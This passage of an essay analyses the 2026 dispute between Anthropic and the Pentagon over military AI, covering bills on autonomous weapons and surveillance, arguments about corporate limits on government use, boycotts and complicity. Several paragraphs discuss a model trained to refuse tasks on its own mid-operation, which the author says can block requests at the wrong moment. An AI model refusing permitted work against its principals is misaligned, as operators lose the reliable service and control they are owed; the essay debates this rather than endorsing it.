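Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan who sits on the Armed Services Committee, took the opposite approach the same month by proposing to limit the Pentagon itself. According to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, her AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

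Slotkin's bill would probably forbid a Pentagon office from profiling millions of Americans using location records, as in the earlier example, whichever company supplied the model. Even Google's contract for "any lawful government purpose" would then no longer allow it. The office could still dispute what counts as spying, but the dispute would be over a law that courts and inspectors can apply.

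Slotkin thought the quarrel with Anthropic might never have happened if the limits in her bill had already been law, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026). That seems partly right. Anthropic would have had less reason to insist on its two restrictions, but the Pentagon also objected in principle to a supplier setting any limits, and her bill doesn't resolve that objection.

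She hoped to get her limits into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A provision in that bill becomes law unless someone removes it, while a bill introduced by a single senator usually fails in committee.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its version of the annual defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but gives more detail on what this involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system, step in and shut it down. The system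 must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text also forbids letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

The records could matter more than the general principle, because investigators could examine them after a disastrous strike. The committee would also have the Pentagon log failures and near misses in a central repository.

But the committee's text is much weaker than Anthropic's restrictions. The committee didn't forbid fully autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A drone could choose and attack its own targets if it had passed review and an operator could intervene. That is closer to OpenAI's July principles than to Anthropic's refusal. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, so it might do little to restrict the office with the location records.

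Writing the directive's rules into law would still stop the Pentagon from changing them on its own. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update the directive within 90 days. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) explains that the Senate provision would effectively override that order where it conflicted with human control. Senator Mark Kelly, the Arizona Democrat who added the provision, then voted against the whole defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. His vote shows that even a senator who wrote a limit on AI may have to weigh it against the rest of the bill.

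The House passed its own defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the bill's programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which overlaps with the Senate's repository. An earlier MeriTalk article, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, reports that the committee's bill also had a framework for deploying AI models faster.

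On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, after Democrats objected to the war and the overall cost. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, as of mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate version. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and their negotiators could drop the rules on human judgment.

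### Prospects in the new Congress

The outgoing Congress could still finish the defence bill before January. Any bill it leaves unfinished will expire, and the new Congress will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Slotkin's allies will have more say over the next defence bill.

They will still need Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future noted to reporters after the election. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber. The industry therefore needs only a minority in Congress to block a limit, even one that most voters support.

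In 2026, Republicans voted down a measure to protect companies like Anthropic but accepted one on human control of weapons, much as one would expect from the polls. A measure like Liccardo's is likely to fail again while Trump is president, since he would have to sign a law against his own administration's conduct. Limits in the defence bill have better prospects because he would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. He might still do that, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto.

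It is harder to predict whether a ban on analysing purchased data about Americans would pass. Such a ban has support among Republican voters, but the Pentagon reportedly let its talks with Anthropic fail rather than give up this power, and the Senate committee chose vaguer wording.

Democrats can act fastest through oversight. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive. If he and his colleagues use some to investigate the Pentagon's AI agreements, the public may at least learn whether OpenAI got better terms than Anthropic. But they may prefer to question executives about jobs and data centres, issues that won them more votes.

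### When developers pay for the campaign to restrain them

Anthropic is the largest known donor on the side of stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge.

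Critics reasonably object that a company shouldn't help choose the people who will regulate it. It may favour rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't, or rules that forbid only what it has already decided not to do. Slotkin's bill, for example, would ban uses that Anthropic already refuses, so it would cost Anthropic almost nothing and would stop its rivals from taking the business. Voters who wanted to stop building data centres, or to slow AI down much more than Anthropic would like, had no network of comparable size. Guardrails Alliance, a group more critical of the industry, spent at least $1 million against two candidates, who both lost.

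Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If Anthropic's money pays for lobbying and policy advertisements, the network can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

A better reply is that a self-interested donor may still support a good law. SB 53 binds Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a ban on mass surveillance would protect people whoever paid for the campaign. It would also be odd to criticise Anthropic for campaigning too little for regulation, as some did when it rewrote its safety framework, and then for funding such a campaign. If it had stayed out, Leading the Future would have had far less opposition, and legislators would have heard mainly from donors who wanted fewer rules.

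This reply is persuasive for particular laws but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Public First would be more convincing if it also campaigned for rules that Anthropic would find expensive, most obviously a legal duty to pause when protections are inadequate. That duty would replace the promise Anthropic dropped in February.

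## May a company limit what an elected government does with its product?

Even a voter who wants strict limits on military AI may doubt that a company should set them. Pentagon officials based their public case against Anthropic on that doubt, and several independent writers defended it better than they did.

### The argument from democratic authority

The argument runs as follows:

1. Elected officials, and the people they appoint, should make military decisions.
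2. A supplier that restricts how the armed forces use its product takes a share in those decisions.
3. Voters didn't choose the supplier's executives and can't remove them.
4. Suppliers should therefore accept any lawful use.

According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Pentagon CTO Emil Michael told reporters in February 2026 that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. He said a company that adds its own rules is making policy, which is "not democratic". Semafor reports that the military thinks it should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other weapon it buys.

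Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, asks in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* what standard could settle which uses are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, goes further and would let the government decide whom he sells to. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to apply standards beyond the law when choosing customers wants a "corporatocracy". He also told Axios that he would have treated Anthropic more harshly than Hegseth did (*Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026). Luckey has an interest in pleasing the Pentagon because he sells to it, but his argument doesn't depend on this interest.

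In a post Thompson quotes, Luckey points out that even simple restrictions require difficult judgements. Whoever interprets a contract that allows autonomous systems only for defence is partly making defence policy, because they have to decide what counts as autonomous and whether it is defensive to protect a ship during an attack or to park an aircraft carrier near a hostile country.

However, the premises don't quite support the conclusion. A company that sells nothing to the military has no part in its decisions, so the premises show at most that a company should either accept any lawful use or not sell to the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon in this dispute, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects when the supplier of a critical system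 keeps control over how the military lawfully uses it.

### Refusing a sale and vetoing an operation

A company that declines a contract leaves the armed forces free to buy elsewhere. If it sells with a written restriction, officials know from the start what they can't do with the product and can plan around it. But a company does have a veto if it must approve each operation or can switch off its product during one.

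Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual use cases, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) adds that the contract didn't let Anthropic suddenly cut off the military, however strongly the company objected to a use, and that the Pentagon soon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic's contract gave it no veto over an operation in progress.

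Luckey's worry about interpretation remains, but a contract can specify who interprets it in an emergency. The Pentagon could have reserved that decision for its own lawyers and left Anthropic to complain afterwards or end the contract in an orderly way. Commanders would have had certainty, and the restriction would still have had some force.

Refusing a sale becomes more like a veto when the buyer depends on one supplier. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised for classified work. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports that Anthropic's disputed question about Claude's role in the January raid on Venezuela made the official, Michael, imagine a model refusing a task in the next such operation. He warned Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative to Claude.

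Michael's remedy was to bring in every leading developer on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. Redundancy requires several suppliers, but they don't all have to accept the same terms. If one developer forbids a use, the Pentagon can turn to another that permits it. Identical terms matter only if all the good suppliers would otherwise refuse the same use. Once eight companies had agreed in May to work on classified networks, dependence on one supplier was no longer a strong reason to object to Anthropic's restrictions.

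A model trained to refuse a task on its own is harder to defend, because nobody at the company makes a decision at that moment and a commander has no one to argue with. The appeals court counted such training against Anthropic, while accepting that the company might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

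That reasoning applies to many ordinary products. The National Law Review suggests that the government could now designate a software provider because the provider can cut off customers who don't pay. The ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

A developer can restrict military use through its contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A contractual restriction won't stop a commander in the middle of an operation, but the company can hardly enforce it on a classified network. A trained refusal is effective, but it sometimes blocks a request at the wrong moment. Michael told reporters "We want guardrails", as long as they suit military work. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to disclose what its model refuses and for the military to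 test the model before relying on it.

### What the law leaves open

Congress hasn't decided some of the questions that the phrase "any lawful use" seems to leave to it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*), while Amodei wrote that some of it is legal. They may mean different things by surveillance, since tapping Americans' phones without a warrant is generally illegal but buying commercial records usually isn't.

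Amos Toh told Hendrix that large-scale analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, though neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has addressed it directly. He also doubts that fully autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from military targets as the law of war requires. If he is right, the "any lawful use" standard permits less than the Pentagon assumes. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first, and a court might never hear the question if the project is classified. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by Common Dreams, called the standard "cold comfort" because the department's leaders had routinely sidelined career military lawyers.

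Thompson also sees the gap in the law, and writes that many safeguards people thought they had were really due to the effort surveillance used to take. If an analyst needs one working day to turn purchased records into a profile of one person, profiling three million people would take 12,000 analysts a full year, at 250 working days each. No agency would try that, so legislators had little reason to forbid it, but a model might do the same work in days.

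Thompson says one might have hoped that telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's against the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. That is hard to reconcile with his view that executives should leave such decisions to Congress and the president.

Congress didn't pass the lawful-use requirement, so Michael's complaint about rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" applies to it too. Hegseth imposed the requirement by memorandum, which he could do as a buyer, and a company that rejects a buyer's terms isn't overruling Congress. If Congress had debated bulk data analysis and deliberately allowed it, a supplier's refusal would be a more serious challenge to the voters' representatives. Because Congress hadn't done so, the refusal mostly left the question open.

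In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander writes that AI surveillance of citizens is something "we should at least have a chance to think over". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer who resigned from OpenAI in March, similarly said that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation than they got.

### Who answers to the voters

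Amodei, Hegseth and Michael are all unelected, but Hegseth and Michael answer to a president whom voters chose, which is a real difference. Wiblin replies with a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use as to let the military use AI however it wants, and he asks whether denying people what they want is so democratic. But elected governments may make unpopular decisions between elections, and people who answer a poll don't appoint Anthropic to represent them.

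Voters can judge officials only on what they know about. Rosen notes in *Expert Comment* that the Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated their safeguards "behind closed doors, and without congressional oversight". Toh told Hendrix that Congress had recently required the Pentagon to report when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, a requirement he considered the bare minimum. An executive who publishes his restrictions is more open to criticism than an official who signs a secret contract. But voters can't remove the executive, and Congress can demand to see the contract.

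The government also agreed to Anthropic's restrictions in the original contract, so they were partly the decision of officials who answered to an elected president. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as a barrier to a less scrupulous successor. It would be a weak barrier, since a successor can demand new terms. In this case, the same secretary demanded them within months.

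Wiblin has a better reply to Luckey, who asks whether Anthropic's defenders believe in democracy. He thinks Luckey confuses elected leaders' control of the military with a duty of citizens to do what those leaders ask. Democracies normally let people refuse to work on projects they oppose. This is a good answer to the claim that a company must sell to the government, but it doesn't show that a company that has chosen to sell may supervise each operation.

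### Leaving it to Congress, and distrusting the company

Several people on opposite sides of the dispute want Congress to decide. Compact quotes Amodei as saying that "Congress needs to act here" and that a private company and the Pentagon shouldn't be arguing about this in the long term. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) sympathises with Thompson's side but complains that Congress is absent from the affair.

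The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen until Congress acts. Michael thinks the Pentagon may insist on every use that Congress hasn't forbidden. Amodei thinks the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and suppliers may choose what to sell. Amodei's rule seems better while other suppliers exist, because the Pentagon can still get what it wants from them, whereas a surveillance programme could be very hard for the public to undo. Amodei admits that Congress "doesn't move fast", so this temporary arrangement could last for years.

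Other critics are uneasy about relying on Anthropic. A commentary in Fortune (2026) finds something to admire in its refusal but calls the situation "upside down", because voters should be sovereign and the company could change its mind at any time. The worry about a change of mind is reasonable, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development that same week. Noah Smith, an economics writer, thinks the real issue is a struggle between the corporation and the nation-state for ultimate power (Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*).

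Thompson's main argument is also about power. He calls Luckey's democratic argument good but says his own is "more basic and brutal". Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. If AI becomes that powerful, he writes, the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position.

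Gruber reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read Thompson's argument as a case for fascism. Thompson says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, but he shifts between predicting what governments will do and telling companies to accept it. Wiblin objects that an act can be predictable and still be wrong. He adds that a government that feared AI companies' power would regulate every leading developer, because accepting looser contract terms wouldn't make OpenAI or xAI less dangerous. Thompson concedes that current models don't rival the military. If later ones do, a lawful-use clause would hardly restrain the companies that own them.

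An opinion article on Fox News proposes that the government own its core military algorithms instead of leasing them, much as it directed the Manhattan Project. No supplier could then restrict how the government uses them. But the same gaps in the law would remain, and the public would lose the supplier as one of the few outsiders who might object.

### Unreliable products and wrongful uses

Amodei gave different reasons for his two restrictions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought they were too unreliable for now. Judge Lin blurred this difference at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* by describing both restrictions as claims that Claude isn't ready for safe use.

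The two grounds differ in whether Amodei's objection would survive if the model worked perfectly. Most of his objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, though he would still want proper oversight of them. Mass surveillance would become more effective, and so worse by his standards.

The Pentagon has more reason to heed an objection about reliability. Even an officer who dislikes Amodei's politics should listen when he says the product doesn't work. His company knows a good deal about how its model fails, the military also wants weapons that hit the right targets, and tests can settle many disagreements between them.

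But the developer's expertise covers only part of the decision. The developer can measure how often a model misidentifies objects, but whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react, where that rate may be much better than waiting for an operator. Over a crowded city, errors at the same rate could kill civilians.

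Officials have the better claim to choose between such risks. Michael said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk (SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). An interviewee in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* agrees that Amodei shouldn't decide when autonomous weapons are ready, but thinks the Pentagon should have just cancelled the contract. The appeals court treated balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

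Officials can still judge those risks badly. In a January memorandum quoted by Rosen, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That gives a supplier good reason to be careful, because its product might kill civilians who had no say in accepting those risks. The supplier may refuse to provide a product for a job the product can't do, but it should say which test results would change its mind, since an objection that no test result could change is a moral one.

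A moral objection gives the Pentagon less reason to change its plans, since Anthropic's executives have no special knowledge of right and wrong. But it does give the executives a reason to stay out of the work themselves, and the Pentagon can respect that by buying from another company.

The argument that a company should defer to an elected government is weakest for mass surveillance. Officials get their authority from voters who can remove them, and officials who can profile millions of those voters could identify and intimidate their opponents. The argument is much stronger when a company objects to a particular war or weapon.

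### When the reader dislikes the limit

Most people who praised Anthropic probably disliked the uses it refused. Defending a company's right to refuse is harder when one supports the use. Suppose a leading developer won't serve border enforcement agencies because its executives think deportations are cruel. Suppose another forbids using its model to defend an ally because its executives want America to stay out of foreign wars. Few readers will like both refusals. Both uses are lawful, and voters may have recently elected a president who promised them.

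Luckey would tell both companies to supply the government, and Angelo reports that he would say the same whoever was in the White House. That consistency is a merit of his view. But it also means companies would have to serve the administration their critics fear most, in everything the law hadn't yet forbidden.

Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse should also defend the developer's right to turn away the border agency, provided the developer states its limit before signing and doesn't abandon work in progress, and the agency can still buy a comparable model elsewhere. They don't have to approve of the decision. People who want stricter enforcement could criticise the company or switch to a rival, just as QuitGPT's organisers attacked OpenAI partly because ICE used a tool built on its model.

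Timing matters more in the case of the ally's defence. If the developer declines the work in peacetime and a competitor takes it, the case is much like the border one. If the developer's model is the only one on the military's networks and the attack has begun, withdrawing it could largely determine how much help the ally gets. The developer's executives would then be making foreign policy, as Luckey fears. So the developer should keep supplying the model until the military has a replacement, which Amodei offered to do. If it won't, the government would have a good case for compelling it under a law with public terms and court review.

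Microsoft's decision to cut off services to Unit 8200 was a milder version of this case. Some who applauded it would probably have been furious if Microsoft had done the same to a Ukrainian unit.

Wiblin argues that people may care about both who decides and what they decide. Someone can think that cities should control zoning and still oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing. That isn't hypocritical unless they support the proper process only when they like the result. Someone who would let Anthropic refuse surveillance but force another developer to serve the border agency needs a reason beyond politics for treating the two companies differently.

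Voters who regret a border policy can elect a different government, but surveillance could be used to weaken the opposition they would need. Officials therefore have more reason to accept a company's limit on using its product for surveillance than a limit on using it for border enforcement. That difference doesn't justify punishing a company for setting the second limit.

Even a fair rule for individual companies could produce a bad result if they all had similar politics. Suppose every leading developer refused to supply the border agency. Each would be within its rights, but together a handful of executives would block a policy that voters had chosen. They wouldn't need to collude, since they hire from the same pool of engineers and worry about many of the same customers. Congress could then fairly require them to supply the agency, or pay for a public model. The Pentagon didn't face this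 problem in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

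## Should the public press companies, and for which standards?

Even if a company is entitled to forbid some uses of its product, it doesn't follow that others are entitled to push it to do so. Customers who leave a developer over a contract are trying to change what other people do, often on an issue that their fellow citizens disagree about, so they need a justification separate from the company's right to set limits.

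### The argument for pressure

The case rests on five premises. Campaigners usually state the first four and take the last for granted.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Some uses of AI, and some shortcuts in building it, do serious harm | Factual about what happens, moral about how bad it is |
| Companies have strong reasons to allow them | Factual |
| The law does not yet stop them | Factual, though lawyers dispute parts of it |
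| Outsiders can change the companies' reasons at a tolerable cost | Factual about what works, moral about which costs are tolerable |
| People who can help prevent serious harm at a tolerable cost have reason to do so | Moral |

If all five are true, people who can apply pressure have reason to apply it.

Few people would reject the last premise. Palmer Luckey would probably reject the first, at least for weapons, if he thinks an autonomous system guarding a base does more good than harm. Tests could settle part of that dispute, but not how to weigh a soldier's life against a bystander's. The second and third premises have good support, since about nine weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, eight companies accepted work on its classified networks, and US agencies may still buy records about Americans without a warrant. The fourth premise is the weakest. Its best support is two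 sentences that OpenAI added to its contract after a weekend of protest, but lawyers and employees were also pressing for changes at the time.

The conclusion is also modest, because a reason to do something isn't a duty to do it. A teacher who plans her lessons with ChatGPT may weigh the contract against the hours she would lose by switching. *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations* cites a stricter view from the philosopher Pickard, who thinks it wrong to stay out of a boycott when many people have already joined for an urgent moral purpose and one more participant could be essential to its success. One subscriber among 900 million weekly users is almost never essential, though a large university might be.

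Someone who believes a model's refusals endanger soldiers can use the same argument to press Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and the last four premises support dropping them nearly as well as keeping them. The argument doesn't support a particular standard until somebody has defended the first premise for that standard.

### The duty of managers to owners

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that managers who pursue social goals are spending other people's money. He describes an executive as the agent of the company's owners, who generally want as much profit as they can get within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who gives up profit for a cause in effect taxes the shareholders, customers or staff and decides how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him. The executive probably also knows little about the cause, since the owners chose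 him for his skill at running a business.

Most of this doesn't apply to customers. Friedman says they could spend their own money on a cause if they wished, and someone who cancels a subscription is doing that. If enough customers would leave over a dropped restriction, keeping it is the profitable choice, and a manager who keeps it is serving the owners. Lechterman and colleagues think Friedman would still object, because the company would have to fake its motives and the pretence would eventually cost it money. Friedman does dislike the pretence, but he writes that he can't summon much indignation about it.

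Friedman offers less support to investors who press a company, because he objects that activist shareholders make the other shareholders pay for causes they never chose. But he accepts that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance the owners' returns against a stated public purpose. Anyone who buys shares in such a company has accepted some sacrifice of profit, but hasn't agreed to any particular sacrifice.

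The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives a more general answer in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that society lets companies chase profit because competition, under the right conditions, produces efficient results. Those conditions fail when a company can push costs onto people outside the deal, knows much more than its customers do, or has too little competition. Profits made by exploiting such a failure are not justified, so Heath thinks managers should forgo them even where the law doesn't prohibit them. He doesn't ask managers to fight poverty or inflation, the sort of projects Friedman objected to.

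This covers much of what campaigners want from AI developers. If a Pentagon office profiles millions of people from their location records, as in the earlier example, the developer and the office gain from the contract, while the people in the records are harmed and have no part in the deal. If thieves steal a badly protected model, many of their victims will never have bought anything from the developer. A company that exaggerates its safety testing exploits its customers' ignorance.

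Heath's approach is less useful for a purely moral limit. If a developer refuses to serve a border agency because its executives think deportations are cruel, it isn't correcting a market failure, and Friedman's complaint that the executives are making policy with the owners' money fully applies.

### Boycotts as private lawmaking

The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that people who use their purchases to change how others behave are doing something like lawmaking, and should accept the restraints that go with it. Otherwise, as Lechterman and colleagues explain his view, people who are better organised and better off get a disproportionate say in questions that concern everybody. Hussain also wanted the market to remain a place where people who disagree about politics can still do business. Boycotts also mix argument with bargaining, since OpenAI's managers had to consider how many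 subscribers would leave as well as whether the critics were right.

With military AI, the inequality crosses borders. An American with a $20 subscription has some influence over OpenAI, while a family living near a target that a model helped select probably has none. OpenAI's amendment protected Americans from surveillance but did not change the weapons clause. This fits the pattern Hussain described, even though the boycott's organisers had asked for limits on both surveillance and weapons.

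Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote Hussain's six conditions for campaigns. A campaign must not deprive anyone of basic liberties, must pursue a reasonable conception of the common good, and must avoid issues that the formal democratic process has already addressed. It must make decisions in a representative and deliberative way and produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of legislation. It must also aim to raise awareness of the issue and, where necessary, put it on the legislative agenda.

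QuitGPT could meet most of these on military AI, because Congress hadn't settled the matter and members soon began proposing bills. It falls short on representation, because several dozen organisers ran the campaign and nothing suggests that the millions of supporters they claimed had a vote on its demands.

Fink and Schubert object to how Hussain separates protest from ordinary shopping. If two people cancel ChatGPT, one over the Pentagon contract and the other because Claude writes better code, OpenAI loses $20 a month from each. Under Hussain's rules, only the protester must satisfy democratic conditions. He could escape them by caring only about himself and buying the best product, but it would be strange if that made him a better person. Hussain exempts ordinary shopping because markets make many people better off without making others worse off. But ordinary shopping also reshapes society,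 so by his own reasoning it should be both subject to the conditions and exempt from them.

These criticisms weaken Hussain's rule more than the concern behind it. One customer has too little power to need a mandate, whatever their motive, but we can reasonably expect more from someone who directs a million customers, because they have much more power.

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism. They count buying and refusing to buy, along with political activism, volunteering and donations, among the ways people try to improve the world. Volunteers don't need a representative vote to start a food bank, so it isn't obvious why boycotters should need one, although a boycott, unlike a food bank, threatens someone with losses. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, argues that consumers may pursue genuinely good changes without democratic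 procedure where institutions are unjust.

Hussain's objection also seems to assume that money counts for less in politics than in the market, which was doubtful for AI policy in 2026. Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to Leading the Future equals what about 104,000 people pay for a year of ChatGPT Plus. Elections have rules and a final vote count, which boycotts lack, but a boycotter can fairly reply that the rich have a lot of influence in both.

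Boycotters can also accuse a company unfairly, and the company gets no trial. Linda Radzik argues in *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017) that the justification for a boycott depends partly on whether the boycotters are keeping clear of a wrong, protesting it, pressing for change or punishing the wrongdoer. Someone who quietly cancels needs only enough evidence to satisfy themselves, but people who set out to punish a company in public owe it good evidence and a chance to answer, much as Anthropic was owed notice before the Pentagon designated it a risk.

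### What a refusal can change

Refusing seems pointless if another supplier will step in, and it may do harm if that supplier is less careful. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms, even though a competitor was likely to accept them, and the contract went to another company. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic would have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing but not by losing one contract.

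A little algebra shows when refusing reduces harm. Let h be the expected harm if the careful company supplies the buyer, k the expected harm if a replacement does, and q the chance that the buyer finds a replacement. By refusing, the company changes the expected harm from h to qk. It therefore reduces the harm only if

q < h/k.

If the replacement would be no more harmful than the careful company, refusing can't increase the expected harm. If the replacement would do 25% more harm, refusing reduces expected harm only when the chance of a replacement is below 80%. If it would do twice as much harm, that chance must be below 50%.

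Much depends, then, on how differently the two suppliers would behave after signing, and a contract that allows any lawful use removes most of the difference. If both supply equally capable models and neither can object to a lawful operation, the office with the location records can do the same work with either. A careful company can argue that it should supply the Pentagon rather than leave the job to a worse company, but only if it keeps some limit that the other would have given up. OpenAI could make this argument about its ban on tracking Americans through purchased data, provided the ban holds, but Google could hardly make it about its own, much weaker clause.

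A refusal may also make the buyer pay more or accept stricter contract terms. Within days of dropping Claude, the Pentagon accepted a limit on purchased data in its deal with OpenAI that was close to the one it had resisted from Anthropic. Unless the Pentagon had already offered Anthropic the same wording, Anthropic's refusal may have won a concession that ended up in a rival's contract.

Refusing a contract could also delay the uses a company objects to. OpenAI's models still had to be made ready after it signed, but the Pentagon was phasing Claude out gradually, so it may never have been without a model. At most, Anthropic's refusal delayed the uses it had prohibited. Such a delay is valuable if legislators use it to set limits, but Congress had passed no limit on either use by the time the Pentagon announced the eight agreements.

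The refusal may have done more to strengthen the norm, meaning what people in the industry and in government regard as acceptable. OpenAI said it held the same red lines, and within weeks Senator Slotkin proposed similar limits in a bill. But Google's contract and OpenAI's July principles set looser limits, so companies were endorsing the norm while writing exceptions into it. So far, the norm seems to have affected legislators' proposals more than the suppliers' contracts.

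### A company's share in the wrong

Even if a refusal changed none of these things, many people would think that a company should keep out of a serious wrong. Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give an account of why in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a short summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that is at least potentially causal. On their account, someone who knowingly makes such a contribution is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims.

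"Somebody else would have done it" is a poor excuse on this account. Lepora and Goodin describe a firing squad of four. If any one marksman had held his fire, the other three would still have killed the victim, so no single marksman made the difference. But each would have made the difference if the other three guns had jammed, so Lepora and Goodin call each shot potentially essential.

A developer on the Pentagon's classified networks is in a similar position. Because it has several competitors there, its model will seldom determine whether the Pentagon can do a task, though it would if the others failed or refused. The comparison is imperfect because all four marksmen fire, whereas a standby supplier does nothing until somebody calls on it. The argument also risks applying too widely, since if any imaginable breakdown counts, almost everyone contributes to almost everything. The size of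 a company's share therefore matters more than whether it has one.

According to Lepora and Goodin, blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much it contributes, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose profiling millions of Americans from their location records is a grave wrong. It is equally grave whoever supplies the model, but some suppliers can be much more to blame than others. A developer that sold a general model and couldn't have known about the project contributed little and is hardly to blame. One that trained the model to refuse less at the office's request, or sent engineers to help with the profiles, contributed much more and must have had some idea of the purpose.

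*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, describes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people as full partners in the wrong, like the getaway driver in a bank robbery. A developer that adapted a model for a known surveillance programme would be in much the same position. A company also cannot escape blame by agreeing to terms that prevent it from seeing what the buyer does, because it chose to be ignorant.

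Complicity is a reason to refuse, but other reasons can outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Aid workers who compromise with a militia to reach the wounded may be an example. Sam Altman made the same kind of argument for the Pentagon deal when he said OpenAI was trying to avoid a much worse outcome. To make it convincing, he would have to show what the worse outcome was and why only a signed contract could prevent it.

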